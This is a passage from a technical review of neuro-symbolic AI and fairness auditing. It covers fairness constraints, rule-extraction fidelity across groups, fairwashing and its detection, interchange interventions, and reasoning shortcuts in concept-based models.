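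A more realistic test used data on 856 students. In an earlier study, researchers had primed people to underestimate male students and then asked them to predict who would pass an exam. Adriaensen and colleagues trained networks on these predictions and tested them on the real exam results. ProbLog4Fairness did better than the other correction methods, but not as well as a network trained on the real results. When the team tested the networks against the biased predictions instead, the other methods appeared better. An auditor who has only biased records could therefore choose the wrong method.

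The last test used celebrity photographs with labels for whether the mouth was slightly open. Errors in these labels were related to smiling, high cheekbones and blurred images. Correcting for all three worked much better than correcting for one, so a program that leaves out a source of bias corrects only part of the problem.

### Equal approval rates for improper reasons

A fairness rule can change a biased outcome without changing the biased reasoning behind it. Suppose 500 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for a loan, and the lender's network approves everyone in the south of the city and refuses everyone in the north. If 300 applicants from group A and 200 from group B live in the south, the network approves 60 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B.

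The lender now adds a rule requiring demographic parity. The network could satisfy it with these decisions:

| Applicants | Number | Approved before | Approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, south | 300 | 300 | 250 |
| Group A, north | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Group B, south | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Group B, north | 300 | 0 | 50 |

The network now approves 250 people from each group, or 50 percent. But 900 of the 1,000 decisions are unchanged and still depend on the postcode. The other 100 changed because of group membership and do not depend on whether the applicant can repay.

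Training may even favour this solution. If the training labels are the lender's past decisions, the network's outputs must differ from at least 100 of them to reach parity, and under this solution they differ from exactly 100. The outputs of a network that used ability to repay and not postcodes would probably differ from many more.

Hiding group membership from the network does not make its decisions fair, because it could make the same decisions using a proxy such as the branch where people applied. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez's networks do not use gender or race to make decisions, so they too have to reach parity through other features.

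Counterfactual fairness comes closer to testing the rationale. If the causal diagram includes an arrow from group to postcode, some northern applicants will have counterfactuals who live in the south, and the postcode rule will fail the test. Without that arrow, each counterfactual keeps the same postcode and gets the same decision, so the original network passes. A network can also pass while using irrelevant reasons unrelated to the group.

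Heilmann and colleagues found that suppressing one reason for a biased prediction can strengthen another. In the COMPAS data, changing a defendant's age alone would have reversed an unfavourable prediction more often for Black defendants than for white ones. The researchers added a rule that age should make no difference for Black defendants. The imbalance in age fell below their threshold, but imbalances in other features grew, especially the number of prior convictions. By their overall measure, unfairness still fell from 0.047 to 0.032, while accuracy dropped from 67.5 to 64.5 percent.

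Supporters of these methods can rightly reply that the assumptions are at least written down, so other people can inspect and dispute them. A regulator can ask for evidence that officers wrongly refused 30 percent of good applicants, or object that the diagram has no arrow from group to postcode. A network's weights would be much harder to dispute in this way.

But the written assumptions describe the data or the result the developer wants, not how the network decides. Kestel and Kern point out that a Logic Tensor Network is still a black box when it makes decisions, and that training only increases a rule's degree of truth and cannot guarantee that the rule holds for everyone.

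### Definitions that cannot hold together

A lender also has to choose which fairness rule to write, and some rules conflict. Equalised odds, for example, requires the same error rates in each group. Kestel and Kern explain that this is compatible with demographic parity only if the groups have the same rate of good outcomes or the predictions are unrelated to the outcomes.

Suppose 60 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B would repay a loan. A network that made no errors would approve exactly those people, so its approval rates for the two groups would differ by 20 points. To approve 50 percent of each group, it would have to refuse 10 of every 100 applicants in group A even though they would have repaid, and approve 10 of every 100 in group B even though they would not. It would then approve only 83 percent of the applicants in group A who would repay, but all of those in group B.

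A developer can put both requirements into a Logic Tensor Network, but training can then only find a compromise between them. ProbLog4Fairness does not require a choice between these definitions, but its users must still decide what counts as bias. For example, members of group B may repay less often because past discrimination kept them out of well-paid jobs. Adriaensen and colleagues provide a template for correcting such historical bias, but the lender has to decide whether to use it.

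## How can anyone tell whether extracted rules reflect the network?

A fairness formula constrains a network's decisions but does not describe its reasons, so a lender that wants to know those reasons still has to extract rules and check them. The usual check is fidelity, or how often the rules and the network give the same output, which a program can easily count. Low fidelity is a clear warning, as when NeSyBiCor's rules matched the retrained network less often than before, but high fidelity is harder to interpret.

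### Fidelity for each group

Suppose a lender's network decides on 10,000 applications, 500 of them from a minority group. The extracted rules match all 9,500 decisions for the majority and none of the 500 for the minority. Overall fidelity is 95 percent, but fidelity for the minority is zero. If the network rejected all 500 and the rules approve them, someone who read the rules would conclude that the lender treats the minority generously.

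Measured gaps are smaller, but some are still large. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, trained neural networks and simpler classifiers on data about income, bar exams, reoffending and deaths in intensive care. They fitted explanations that imitate each classifier, including small decision trees and LIME, which fits a simple model around one decision at a time. For the network that predicted who would pass the bar exam, fidelity for the worst-served of five racial groups was 11.5 points below average with the tree and 21.4 points below with LIME. On the intensive-care and reoffending data, no group was more than about one point below average.

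Comparing a group's fidelity with the average can understate the gap between groups. When LIME explained the income network, fidelity for one gender was 6.9 points below average but 20.6 points below fidelity for the other. Both figures can be right only if the gender with lower fidelity made up about two thirds of the people, which in this data set means men. An auditor therefore can't assume that the minority gets the worst explanations.

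Explanations that used fewer features often had larger gaps, which is another drawback of short rule sets. Balagopalan and colleagues also tried fitting the trees to equal numbers of people from each group, but this did not help on most data sets.

Even equal fidelity in every group is not enough, because the direction of the disagreements matters. Count an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0, and let the error be the rules' output minus the network's. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that

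rules' parity gap − network's parity gap = average error in group A − average error in group B

Suppose the network approves 60 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B, a gap of 20 points. The rules disagree with the network on 5 percent of each group, refusing people it approves in group A and approving people it refuses in group B. Their fidelity is 95 percent in both groups, but they approve 55 percent of group A and 45 percent of group B, a gap of only 10 points.

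### The same answers for different reasons

Rules can also match every answer and still give the wrong reason, as the warehouse photographs showed. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove this with two features, *x*₁ and *x*₂, that always have the same value in the data. The classifier answers "yes" if *x*₂ ≥ 0, while the explanation gives the rule as "yes" if *x*₁ ≥ 0. Both always produce the same answer on the data, so fidelity is perfect. If *x*₂ is a prohibited feature and *x*₁ an acceptable one, an auditor reading the explanation would not see that the classifier uses the prohibited feature.

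An input with *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = −1 would expose the difference, but the data contain none. An auditor who can query the classifier could construct one. With real features, though, such an input might describe a person who could not exist, and the auditor might learn little from the network's output about its decisions on real people.

Perfect correlation is rare, but a weaker version of the argument applies when a program can roughly reconstruct a prohibited feature from the others, such as race from postcodes. Lakkaraju and Bastani tested how such explanations affect people, using records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail in the United States. They first asked 47 law students which of 37 features a risk classifier should use. All the students said it should ignore race and gender, and most wanted it to consider earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court.

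The researchers then built a classifier that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two features the students wanted. They also built three sets of rules to explain it. Of the 47 students, 41 took part in the main study. Each saw either the classifier or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Fidelity | Students who would trust the model |
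|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender and both wanted features | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rules with none of these four features | 97.3% | 70% |
| Rules with only the wanted features | 98.2% | 88% |

The researchers warned the students in the instructions that the explanations showed correlations, not causes, but this evidently did not keep them from being misled. The groups had only about ten people each, so the exact percentages are uncertain, although a difference between 9 and 88 percent is hard to attribute to chance. The "black box" was a set of readable rules, so the researchers could show some students how it really worked. The same method could be applied to a neural network, but then nobody could have shown the students the true reasons for comparison.

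### Fairwashing

A company might choose misleading rules on purpose. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, use that term for promoting the false impression that a model respects ethical values. They imagine a group of people who demand an explanation of the decisions about them, and a company that answers with a short list of rules. Their program, LaundryML, searches for the list that minimises

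(1 − *β*) × disagreement with the model + *β* × unfairness + *λ* × number of rules

Unfairness is the parity gap in the rules' answers, and *β* sets its weight in the score. Suppose *β* is 0.5 and two lists are equally long. The first disagrees with the model on 5 percent of cases and has a parity gap of 0.13, so it scores 0.025 + 0.065 = 0.09. The second disagrees on 9 percent but has a gap of 0.05, so it scores 0.045 + 0.025 = 0.07. LaundryML favors lower scores, so it selects the second list even though that list describes the model less accurately.

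In the main experiment, a model that predicted whether people had a high income had a parity gap of 13 points between men and women. One rule list agreed with the model on 90.8 percent of cases but had a gap of only 5.8 points. For a model that predicted reoffending, a rule list cut the apparent gap from 17 to 8 points, but it agreed with the model on just 74.8 percent of cases, which might make an auditor suspicious.

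Explaining decisions one at a time made deception easier. The researchers selected 2,634 women who had received the unfavourable answer from the income model and whose nearest neighbours in the data showed a parity gap. For every one of them, LaundryML found a rule list that gave the same answer as the model and had no parity gap among those neighbours. The model being explained in the main experiments was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, but LaundryML also worked on a neural network in further tests.

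The rule lists matched the model slightly less well on people outside the group that had demanded an explanation. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that an auditor who tested the rules on new people probably couldn't rely on such a drop in fidelity to catch the deception. Their misleading explanations fitted new people about as well as the original group, and also fitted other models trained for the same task. On four data sets, the explanations could halve the apparent unfairness while keeping fidelity above 92, 96, 81 and 90 percent.

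The same thing could happen without any intention to deceive, because a developer choosing among rule sets with similar fidelity may prefer the one that looks most reasonable.

### Can an auditor detect it?

*Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) proposes a test called FRAUD-Detect. It relies on the fact that rules which understate a parity gap usually have to make different mistakes in each group.

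1. The auditor obtains the network's decisions on a set of people, runs the rules on the same people, and divides them by group.
2. For the people the network approved, the auditor calculates how many the rules also approve in each group.
3. The auditor does the same for the people the network refused.
4. A program turns the differences between the groups into a single number, the divergence. If it is above a chosen threshold, the auditor treats the rules as fairwashed.

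In the example with equal fidelity, the rules approve 92 percent of the people the network approved in group A and 100 percent in group B. They approve none of the people the network refused in group A and 8 percent in group B. FRAUD-Detect would register these differences, which are not visible in the two fidelity figures of 95 percent. In one test on the COMPAS reoffending data, halving the rules' parity gap quadrupled the divergence.

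Rules extracted in good faith can also understate a gap. Suppose the rules approve 95 percent of the people the network approved and 5 percent of those it refused, in both groups. If the network approves 60 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B, the rules approve 59 and 41 percent, so their gap is 18 points instead of 20. Shamsabadi and colleagues prove that the rules understate the gap whenever the network is unfair and the rules make errors at the same rates in both groups. The threshold therefore has to allow for unintentional errors.

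A company that knows about the test can exploit this allowance, although Shamsabadi and colleagues describe FRAUD-Detect as robust to informed cheating. For a COMPAS model with a parity gap of 21.4 points, they found high-fidelity explanations that showed no gap and passed at a threshold of 0.2. At a stricter threshold of 0.1, the lowest gap that could pass was 10.7 points, half the model's actual gap.

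The test also needs each person's group and the network's decision about them. An auditor with that information can compare approval rates and find the unequal outcome without any explanation of the network. FRAUD-Detect adds evidence that the company's rules conceal that outcome. It can't detect rules that give false reasons but match every decision the network makes, because such rules have no errors in either group and the divergence is therefore zero.

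Companies can also mislead people through their choice of individual explanations. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, imagine a lender that tells a refused applicant she would have got the loan with a higher income and two more years of work. That is true, but she would also have got it if she had been a man. The lender had said it preferred explanations that change as few facts as possible, but it broke that rule to avoid mentioning gender.

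The lender could also choose the criterion after looking at the options. In another of their examples, counting changed facts favours an explanation that involves gender, while measuring the total size of the changes favours one that does not. Both criteria are standard. Hinns and colleagues found that honest explanations vary so much that even auditors with full access to the procedure often cannot tell them from cherry-picked ones. They recommend setting the procedure in advance and making it reproducible, instead of trying to detect cherry-picking afterwards.

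All these checks assume that the decisions the auditor receives are real. A company might alter them for the audit, so *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proposes comparing them with a second, imperfect source of data. On the income data, the method had an 80 percent chance of detecting randomly altered decisions and a lower chance of detecting other kinds of manipulation.

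Letting people question the model may help too. Lakkaraju and Bastani gave six of their law students a tool that could answer questions such as how the classifier treats defendants of different races. Only one then trusted the classifier. The tool gave accurate answers, but a company that wanted to deceive people could offer one that gave false answers.

### Proofs that cover every input

Fidelity depends on which cases researchers test, but for some networks they can prove that the rules hold for every possible input. Extraction is **sound** if every rule it produces is true of the network, and **complete** if the rules cover everything the network does.

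In *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction from Trained Neural Networks* (2001), d'Avila Garcez, Broda and Gabbay proved both properties for what they called regular networks, in which each input can push the output in only one direction. This lets a program put the combinations of inputs in order and skip those whose answers it can infer from earlier tests. Suppose a network has three yes-or-no inputs (a steady job, savings and a guarantor), and each can only make approval more likely. If the network approves an applicant who has a steady job and savings but no guarantor, it must also approve one who has all three. One test therefore establishes the rule IF steady job AND savings, THEN approve.

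Most networks are not regular, because the effect of one input often depends on the others. A high loan amount might count against a poor applicant but not a rich one. For these networks, d'Avila Garcez, Broda and Gabbay split the network into regular parts, extracted rules from each and combined them. They proved that this method is still sound, but their proof of completeness covers only regular networks. The number of possible input combinations doubles with each additional yes-or-no input, so 30 inputs give more than a billion.

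A sound and complete set of rules would distinguish between the two correlated features, because it would have to match the network even when *x*₁ and *x*₂ differ. If the inputs are facts such as income and postcode, the rules would also show whether the network's decision can depend on each of them, which might be all a lender needs. But if the inputs are the pixels of a photograph, even exact rules would not show whether the network had used snow. Finding that out requires evidence about what happens inside the network.

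### Removing and swapping internal states

A simple form of such evidence is a probe, a small classifier that tries to read a concept from a network's internal numbers. If a probe can read the postcode, the network has kept that information. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that this does not show that the network uses the information for its answer.

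Removing a concept gives stronger evidence. *FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) looks for concepts in an image classifier's internal numbers, then deletes the most important ones and measures how quickly accuracy falls. It also starts with no concepts and adds them back one at a time. If the classifier relies on these concepts, accuracy should fall quickly in the first test and recover quickly in the second.

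Concepts that look sensible to people can fail to preserve the network's predictions. Bhusal and colleagues took photographs that a network had classified perfectly, rebuilt its internal numbers from concepts found by the older method CRAFT, and passed them through the network's final part. Only 40 percent of the train photographs still received the right label. With FACE, which chooses its concepts partly by how well they preserve the network's predictions, accuracy stayed at 100 percent. For a photograph of a rabbit, CRAFT ranked the head as most important and FACE the fur, although most people would probably find the head more natural.

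A rule also describes how concepts combine, and deleting the concepts one at a time does not test this directly. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses a more specific test called an interchange intervention. For example, the lender's network follows the rule IF low income AND northern postcode, THEN refuse. An auditor has found this rule and suspects that a certain group of the network's internal numbers represents "northern postcode".

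1. The auditor runs the network on a northern applicant with a high income and records those internal numbers. The network approves the applicant.
2. The auditor runs it on a southern applicant with a low income. The network approves this applicant too.
3. The auditor runs the southern applicant again, but replaces the suspected numbers with the ones recorded from the northern applicant.
4. According to the rule, the network should now behave as if it had a northern applicant with a low income, and refuse.
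5. The auditor repeats this with many pairs and counts how often the output changes as the rule predicts.

The test is demanding because neither applicant was refused before the swap. A refusal afterwards is hard to explain unless the swapped numbers carry the information they should if the rule is right. If the rule passes for all its concepts and many pairs of inputs, it is a causal abstraction of the network, a simpler description whose steps correspond to steps inside the network.

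The same test can expose the false rule IF low income AND rents, THEN refuse, despite its high fidelity. Suppose the auditor takes a southern renter with a high income and a southern homeowner with a low income, and swaps the numbers that supposedly represent "rents". The rule predicts a refusal for the homeowner, but the network still approves. If the renter had lived in the north, the swapped numbers might have carried the postcode as well, and the false rule could have passed. The auditor therefore has to choose pairs that separate renting from postcode, which requires already suspecting that the postcode matters.

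### When several accounts pass

Passing such a test does not prove that a description is the only right one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. Consider the function "exactly one of *A* and *B*". A network could compute it in at least two ways:

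- (*A* OR *B*) AND NOT (*A* AND *B*)
- (*A* AND NOT *B*) OR (*B* AND NOT *A*)

Both give the right answer in all four cases, but their intermediate steps differ. Interchange interventions may not reveal which steps a particular network uses. Méloux and colleagues found that several algorithms could match the same network under causal tests, and that one algorithm could match different parts of it. Several smaller circuits within a network could also reproduce its behaviour, and a single circuit could have more than one interpretation.

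In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) identify a more general problem. To swap "northern postcode", an auditor needs a map between the network's internal numbers and the concept. Most researchers use linear maps, which only add up weighted numbers, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be linear. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, then under reasonable assumptions any network matches any algorithm.

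Roughly speaking, a powerful map can perform the computation that the auditor attributes to the network. If the internal numbers still contain the applicant's whole file, a complex map could calculate "rents" from it and then choose new numbers that produce whatever output the false rule predicts, so the test would succeed because of the map.

Sutter and colleagues accept that the test can still be informative despite the proof, if researchers make an assumption about how networks store information. The common assumption is that networks store concepts linearly, which would justify allowing only simple, linear maps. But a linear map will miss any concept that a network stores in a more complicated way, and once researchers allow more complex maps, they have no principled way to decide how much complexity is too much. The test's results therefore depend on an assumption that needs evidence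 of its own.

Méloux and colleagues found so many explanations for small networks that restricting the maps may not be enough there. They point to a framework that requires an explanation to satisfy several complementary criteria. Some developers may not need a unique explanation. If two explanations both correctly predict what happens when the postcode changes, a developer can use either to find and test a correction. Claiming that the network follows one particular chain of reasoning requires more evidence than those correct predictions.

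### Networks that are formulas

Another way to avoid the problem is to build a network that people can read directly as a formula. Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, does this with Łukasiewicz logic, which uses degrees of truth, as the fairness formulas did:

- NOT *x*: 1 − *x*
- *x* AND *y*: the larger of 0 and *x* + *y* − 1
- *x* OR *y*: the smaller of 1 and *x* + *y*

Each of these is a sum cut off at 0 and 1, which a simple network unit can also calculate. A unit that has two inputs with weights of 1 and adds a constant of −1 computes exactly *x* AND *y*. With inputs of 0.8 and 0.7, it gives 0.5. With a constant of 0 it computes *x* OR *y*, and a weight of −1 can express NOT. If every unit has a suitable constant and weights of −1, 0 or 1, the network is a logical formula, so there can be no gap in fidelity.

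In one example, the network predicts heart disease from five of 22 available inputs. It calculates how well a patient fits two low-risk descriptions:

- low resting blood pressure AND no abnormal change in an exercise heart test AND no narrowed vessels
- high maximum heart rate AND no narrowed vessels AND NOT the asymptomatic type of chest pain

The formula for disease is NOT the first description AND NOT the second. One healthy patient fits the descriptions to degrees of 0.73 and 0.79, so the disease score is the larger of 0 and 0.27 + 0.21 − 1, which is 0. A patient whose vessels are all narrowed fits neither description and scores 1.

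A reader can check every step with simple arithmetic, but the logic may be surprising. A patient who fits both descriptions to a degree of 0.5 also gets a disease score of 0, because joining two half-true statements with AND gives a completely false one. People without training would probably need some practice to predict the formula's answers.

Training is the main difficulty, because the method needs whole-number weights and ordinary training produces weights such as 0.37. Leandro compared three ways of forcing the weights to whole numbers on six small data sets, with ten runs each. Average accuracy ranged from 47 to 71 percent, on tasks with only two possible answers. One method produced no formula for the breast cancer data because it never reached whole-number weights. Another gave the same answer for every case on five of the six data sets.

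The heart formula did much better, with 85 percent accuracy on the test patients. But the ten reported runs of the same method on the same data all scored 60 percent, so the formula must come from a different run. The paper counts only one formula as readable without any approximation, although the units in the heart formula seem to meet the same conditions. That one formula is for an artificial puzzle, where it reached 97.2 percent accuracy using two features.

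The study did not train ordinary networks for comparison, so it does not show exactly how much accuracy the method loses. The results are still far too weak for the method to replace a lender's network, let alone an image classifier. Even a successful formula, like a symbolic trace, would explain only the steps after its inputs.

### Summarising behaviour or finding the algorithm

How to test an explanation depends on what it is meant to describe. Rules fitted to a network's answers summarise its behaviour, whereas researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer the algorithm inside the network. Sawant and Krejčí describe their usual procedure as a cycle in which researchers divide the network into parts, propose what each part does, test the proposal, for example by swapping internal states, and revise it if it fails.

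The argument for examining a network's internals is that summaries of its behavior can't distinguish between different reasons that lead to the same answers. Sawant and Krejčí cite studies in which classifiers with similar accuracy on the same data received very different rankings of important features. A developer who wants to change a network also benefits from knowing which part to change. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) also criticize approximate explanations in *A Survey on Neuro-Symbolic Auditing*, and consider them legally insufficient in high-stakes cases if they obscure the real basis for a decision. They propose building systems that record their reasoning steps as they compute, as neural-symbolic systems with a reasoner do.

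Summaries have practical advantages. A program can fit rules to a network's answers without access to its weights, and the rules can cover all its decisions at once. Researchers who study mechanisms usually explain one behaviour at a time. They also have to deal with units that respond to several unrelated concepts, which Sawant and Krejčí regard as a core obstacle. Sawant and Krejčí add that the field depends on the hypothesis that similar networks develop similar mechanisms. If that is false, researchers would have to start again with every network.

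A regulator who wants to know which applicants a lender refuses may find a good summary more useful than a diagram of the network's internal steps. The regulator should ask for fidelity in each group, the direction of the errors, and tests on applicants who differ in only one suspected reason. A developer with access to the weights can also use interchange interventions to check the few most important rules, such as one that mentions a postcode, which is much more realistic than reverse-engineering the whole network.

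## Can a system obey its rules and still misuse its symbols?

In a system like DeepProbLog, a reasoner applies the rules to whatever concepts the network outputs, so nobody has to test whether the decisions follow the rules. But the rules do not determine what makes the network output a concept. The link between a symbol and the things in the world that make the system use it is called the symbol's grounding. Concept labels are expensive, so developers usually train such systems on the final answers alone, and the network can learn any grounding that produces the right answers.

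### A red light that is not there

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) describes a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network detects which of the two are in the camera image, and a reasoner applies the rule. The training images are labeled only "stop" or "go". Suppose the network learns to output "red light" for either one and never outputs "pedestrian". The car still stops every time it should, so training has no error to correct.

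A system can obey its rules and answer correctly even when its concepts don't mean what their names suggest. This is called a reasoning shortcut. For example, when a pedestrian steps onto an empty road with no red light, a self-driving car might stop and explain that there is a red light. The rule is a good one and the explanation accurately describes what the reasoner did, but the system has applied the concept "red light" to a pedestrian.

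The shortcut becomes dangerous when somebody reuses the concepts with different rules. Suppose a developer puts the same network in an ambulance and adds a rule that in an emergency it may drive on if there are no pedestrians. When a pedestrian is present, the network outputs "red light", so the ambulance drives on. A formal proof that the ambulance always stops for pedestrians would not help, because it would cover only the cases in which the network outputs "pedestrian".

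A confounder such as snow behind wolves is a fault in the training data, and photographs of wolves on grass would expose it. The merged red light can arise without such a fault, because it gives the right answer even if the training images include every combination of pedestrians and lights.

Bembenek and Murray (2024), in *Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers*, call a system output correct on an image if its final answer is right, and symbol correct if the concepts it passes to the rules are right. A system that adds handwritten digits might read a 3 and a 5 as two 4s and explain its answer as "4 + 4 = 8", which is output correct but not symbol correct. If a developer then replaces addition with subtraction, a symbol-correct system gives the right answer, −2, without further training, while this one gives 0.

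Marra and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which a network is trained only on the rule that the digits in the first two images must add up to the digit in the third. The network can satisfy this rule by labeling every image 0.

### Counting the possible readings

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, showed how to count the shortcuts that a task allows. Let *g* be the combination of concepts that is really in an image, and *α*(*g*) the combination that the network reports. Let *β* be the rule that turns a combination into an answer. A reading *α* fits the training data if

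*β*(*α*(*g*)) = *β*(*g*) for every combination *g* in the training data

One of the readings that fit is the intended one, which reports every combination as it is. All the others are shortcuts. For the car, with all four combinations in the training data, the possibilities are:

| On the road | Right answer | What the network may report |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Go | Neither |
| Pedestrian only | Stop | Pedestrian, red light or both |
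| Red light only | Stop | Pedestrian, red light or both |
| Both | Stop | Pedestrian, red light or both |

This gives 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 readings, of which 26 are shortcuts. In general, *M* combinations that lead to the same answer multiply the count by *Mᴹ*. If the car also had to stop for obstacles, seven of the eight combinations would mean "stop", and there would be 7⁷ = 823,543 readings.

Some shortcuts are more dangerous than others. In an emergency, the ambulance must still stop for a pedestrian, whether or not the light is red. It will stop if the network's report includes "pedestrian" in both cases, as two of the three possible reports do. Any of the three is safe when there is only a red light, so 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 readings are safe. The other 15 would send the ambulance towards a pedestrian in at least one case.

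The count depends on the rules, the combinations in the training data, the training objective and the range of readings the network can learn. Restricting that range can greatly reduce the count. Suppose one network receives only the part of the image where a pedestrian might be, and another receives only the traffic light. When there is neither a pedestrian nor a red light, both networks must report nothing, or the car would stop. When only a pedestrian is present, the traffic-light network's input is unchanged and it still reports nothing, so the other network must report "pedestrian" to make the car stop. The same argument applies to the red light, so only the intended reading remains.

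Gaps in the training data can let a network misread symbols while still obeying the rules. Suppose a network reads digits one at a time and has two training examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It can read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 rules out all such misreadings. The first forces the network to read 5 correctly, and the other sums then determine the remaining digits.

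For larger tasks, a program has to do the counting. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) provides one as part of rsbench, a collection of tasks and tests for studying shortcuts. The program turns the condition above into a logical formula and counts the formula's solutions, so a developer can check a task before training.

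In one demonstration, the system receives three bits, and the training data includes every combination. If the rule asks whether all three bits are 1, the program finds 6 readings, one for each way of ordering the bits. If the rule asks whether the number of 1s is odd, it finds 24, because flipping any two bits also leaves the answer unchanged. Both figures include the intended reading. With only one training example, the second rule allows 192 readings. The program requires a task in which each image has one right set of concepts and each set has one right answer. The real driving photographs in rsbench do not meet these conditions.

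### What the final answers cannot settle

In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues give the general result that final answers alone are not enough to identify the right concepts if the rules give the same answer for different combinations of concepts. In that case, for any network with the right concepts, another network reports different concepts but gives the same answers, and even infinite training data could not distinguish the two.

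The result assumes that the concepts contain everything in the image that matters for the answer, that the training answers follow the rules, and that the network is flexible enough to learn any link between images and concepts. The two separate networks in the driving example break the last assumption, so the result need not hold for them.

According to the theory, the training answers do not favor the intended reading over a shortcut, but this does not mean that a network will learn the shortcut. If the count finds no shortcuts, a network that fits the answers perfectly must have the right concepts, provided that the reasoner meets one further condition. Roughly, uncertainty between two readings that lead to different answers must lower the system's confidence in its answer. DeepProbLog meets this condition, but some systems based on degrees of truth may not.

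Bembenek and Murray prove that for some rules, nobody can be certain that a system is symbol correct, regardless of the network's design or the accuracy of its answers. Their example is a rule that checks whether two handwritten bits differ. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 always gives the right answer, even though it gets both symbols wrong. Reading the bits separately doesn't prevent this, because the two mistakes cancel out.

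Their proof assumes that the network gets no information about the true symbols from anywhere else, so it does not cover a network already trained on digits. This exception matters in practice because many developers now start from large pretrained models. According to the 2026 overview, such models should have learned to separate many everyday concepts, but in recent studies it cites, they failed to recognise some basic visual ones.

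### How often do networks learn shortcuts?

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tested DeepProbLog, Logic Tensor Networks and the semantic loss, which penalises a network when its concepts and answers conflict with the rules. They began with two simple tasks whose training data covered every combination, and trained each system until they had 30 nearly perfect versions of it. Every version learned a shortcut when the task was to decide whether three bits contain an odd number of 1s. When the task was to add two handwritten digits, 96.7 percent of the DeepProbLog versions learned a shortcut, as did 82.9 percent of those using the semantic loss and all of the Logic Tensor Networks. When the researchers made the networks process each bit or digit separately, no version of any system learned a shortcut on either task.

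Separate processing was not enough when the training data had gaps. In a second digit task, the training data included only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. The results are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and combine the share of the system's reports that are right with the share of real cases that it reports. The system trained with the semantic loss scored 99.3 on the sums but 0.2 on the digits, meaning it got almost every sum right while misreading nearly every digit.

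The third test used BDD-OIA, a collection of real photographs taken from cars. The system has to decide which of four actions are safe, using 21 concepts such as red lights and obstacles. DeepProbLog scored 71.4 on the actions and 39.4 on the concepts. Some of these concepts are hard to see, so a low score does not prove that the system has learned a shortcut. But when the researchers trained the network directly on concept labels, its concept score was 60.3, so it could have recognised the concepts much better than it did when it learned only from the actions.

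Bortolotti and colleagues created a computer-generated version of this task so they could also test the emergency rule. The table shows average F1 scores over ten runs.

| System | Actions | Concepts | Actions with the emergency rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 80 | 49 | 62 |
| Logic Tensor Network | 82 | 46 | 72 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 60 | 61 | 45 |
| Ordinary network | 93 | 44 | 47 |
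| Network built on CLIP | 90 | 43 | 81 |

CLIP is a large model pretrained on images and their captions. The concept bottleneck model had the best concepts, but it was the only system that received concept labels, for about 700 images. The last two systems do not report concepts, so the researchers estimated them with TCAV, which can add errors.

DeepProbLog and the Logic Tensor Network lost 18 and 10 points when the rules changed, as one would expect if their concepts were wrong. The CLIP network, which has no written rules, made the best decisions under the emergency rule, even though the first two are the only systems in the table whose traffic rules a developer can replace, which should have helped them.

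### When a score contains more than its name

A concept can also mislead even when it appears correct. A concept bottleneck model passes concept scores, such as 0.95 for "black wings", to a second network that chooses the answer. Concept leakage occurs when a score also carries information that the concept's name does not describe.

Suppose a bird model gives "black wings" a score of 0.95 for crows and 0.85 for blackbirds. A reader would correctly take both scores to mean that the bird has black wings, but the second network can learn that a score above 0.9 means "crow". The difference between the scores may come from the shape of the beak or from the trees in the background, and the explanation will list only black wings. Comparing the concepts with labels would not reveal the problem, because "black wings" is right for both birds.

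Leakage might explain why Koh and colleagues' knee model, when trained with very little weight on the concepts, got slightly worse after true findings replaced its estimates. If the scores had contained only information about the concepts they were named for, the true findings should have helped. But this doesn't prove leakage, since scores on a distorted scale could have the same effect.

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would close this route, because a crow and a blackbird would both score 1. But the model could then no longer pass on its uncertainty about a blurred photograph.

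Models that learn their final step can also learn a wrong rule along with wrong concepts. In an example from the 2026 overview, the task is to decide whether the sum of two digits is odd, and the training data contain every kind of pair except an even digit followed by an odd one. A model could represent each even digit as 0 and each odd digit as 1, then subtract the second from the first. This gives the right answer for all the training pairs, but gives −1 instead of 1 for the missing kind. Labelling the concepts helps less here, because a model can have accurate concepts and still learn the wrong rule.

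### Labelling concepts and adding tasks

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts in the training images. Labeling every pedestrian reduces the 27 readings of the driving rule to four. The network must then report a lone red light correctly, but when there is a pedestrian it may still report a red light that isn't there or miss one that is. Labeling the red lights as well leaves only the intended reading.

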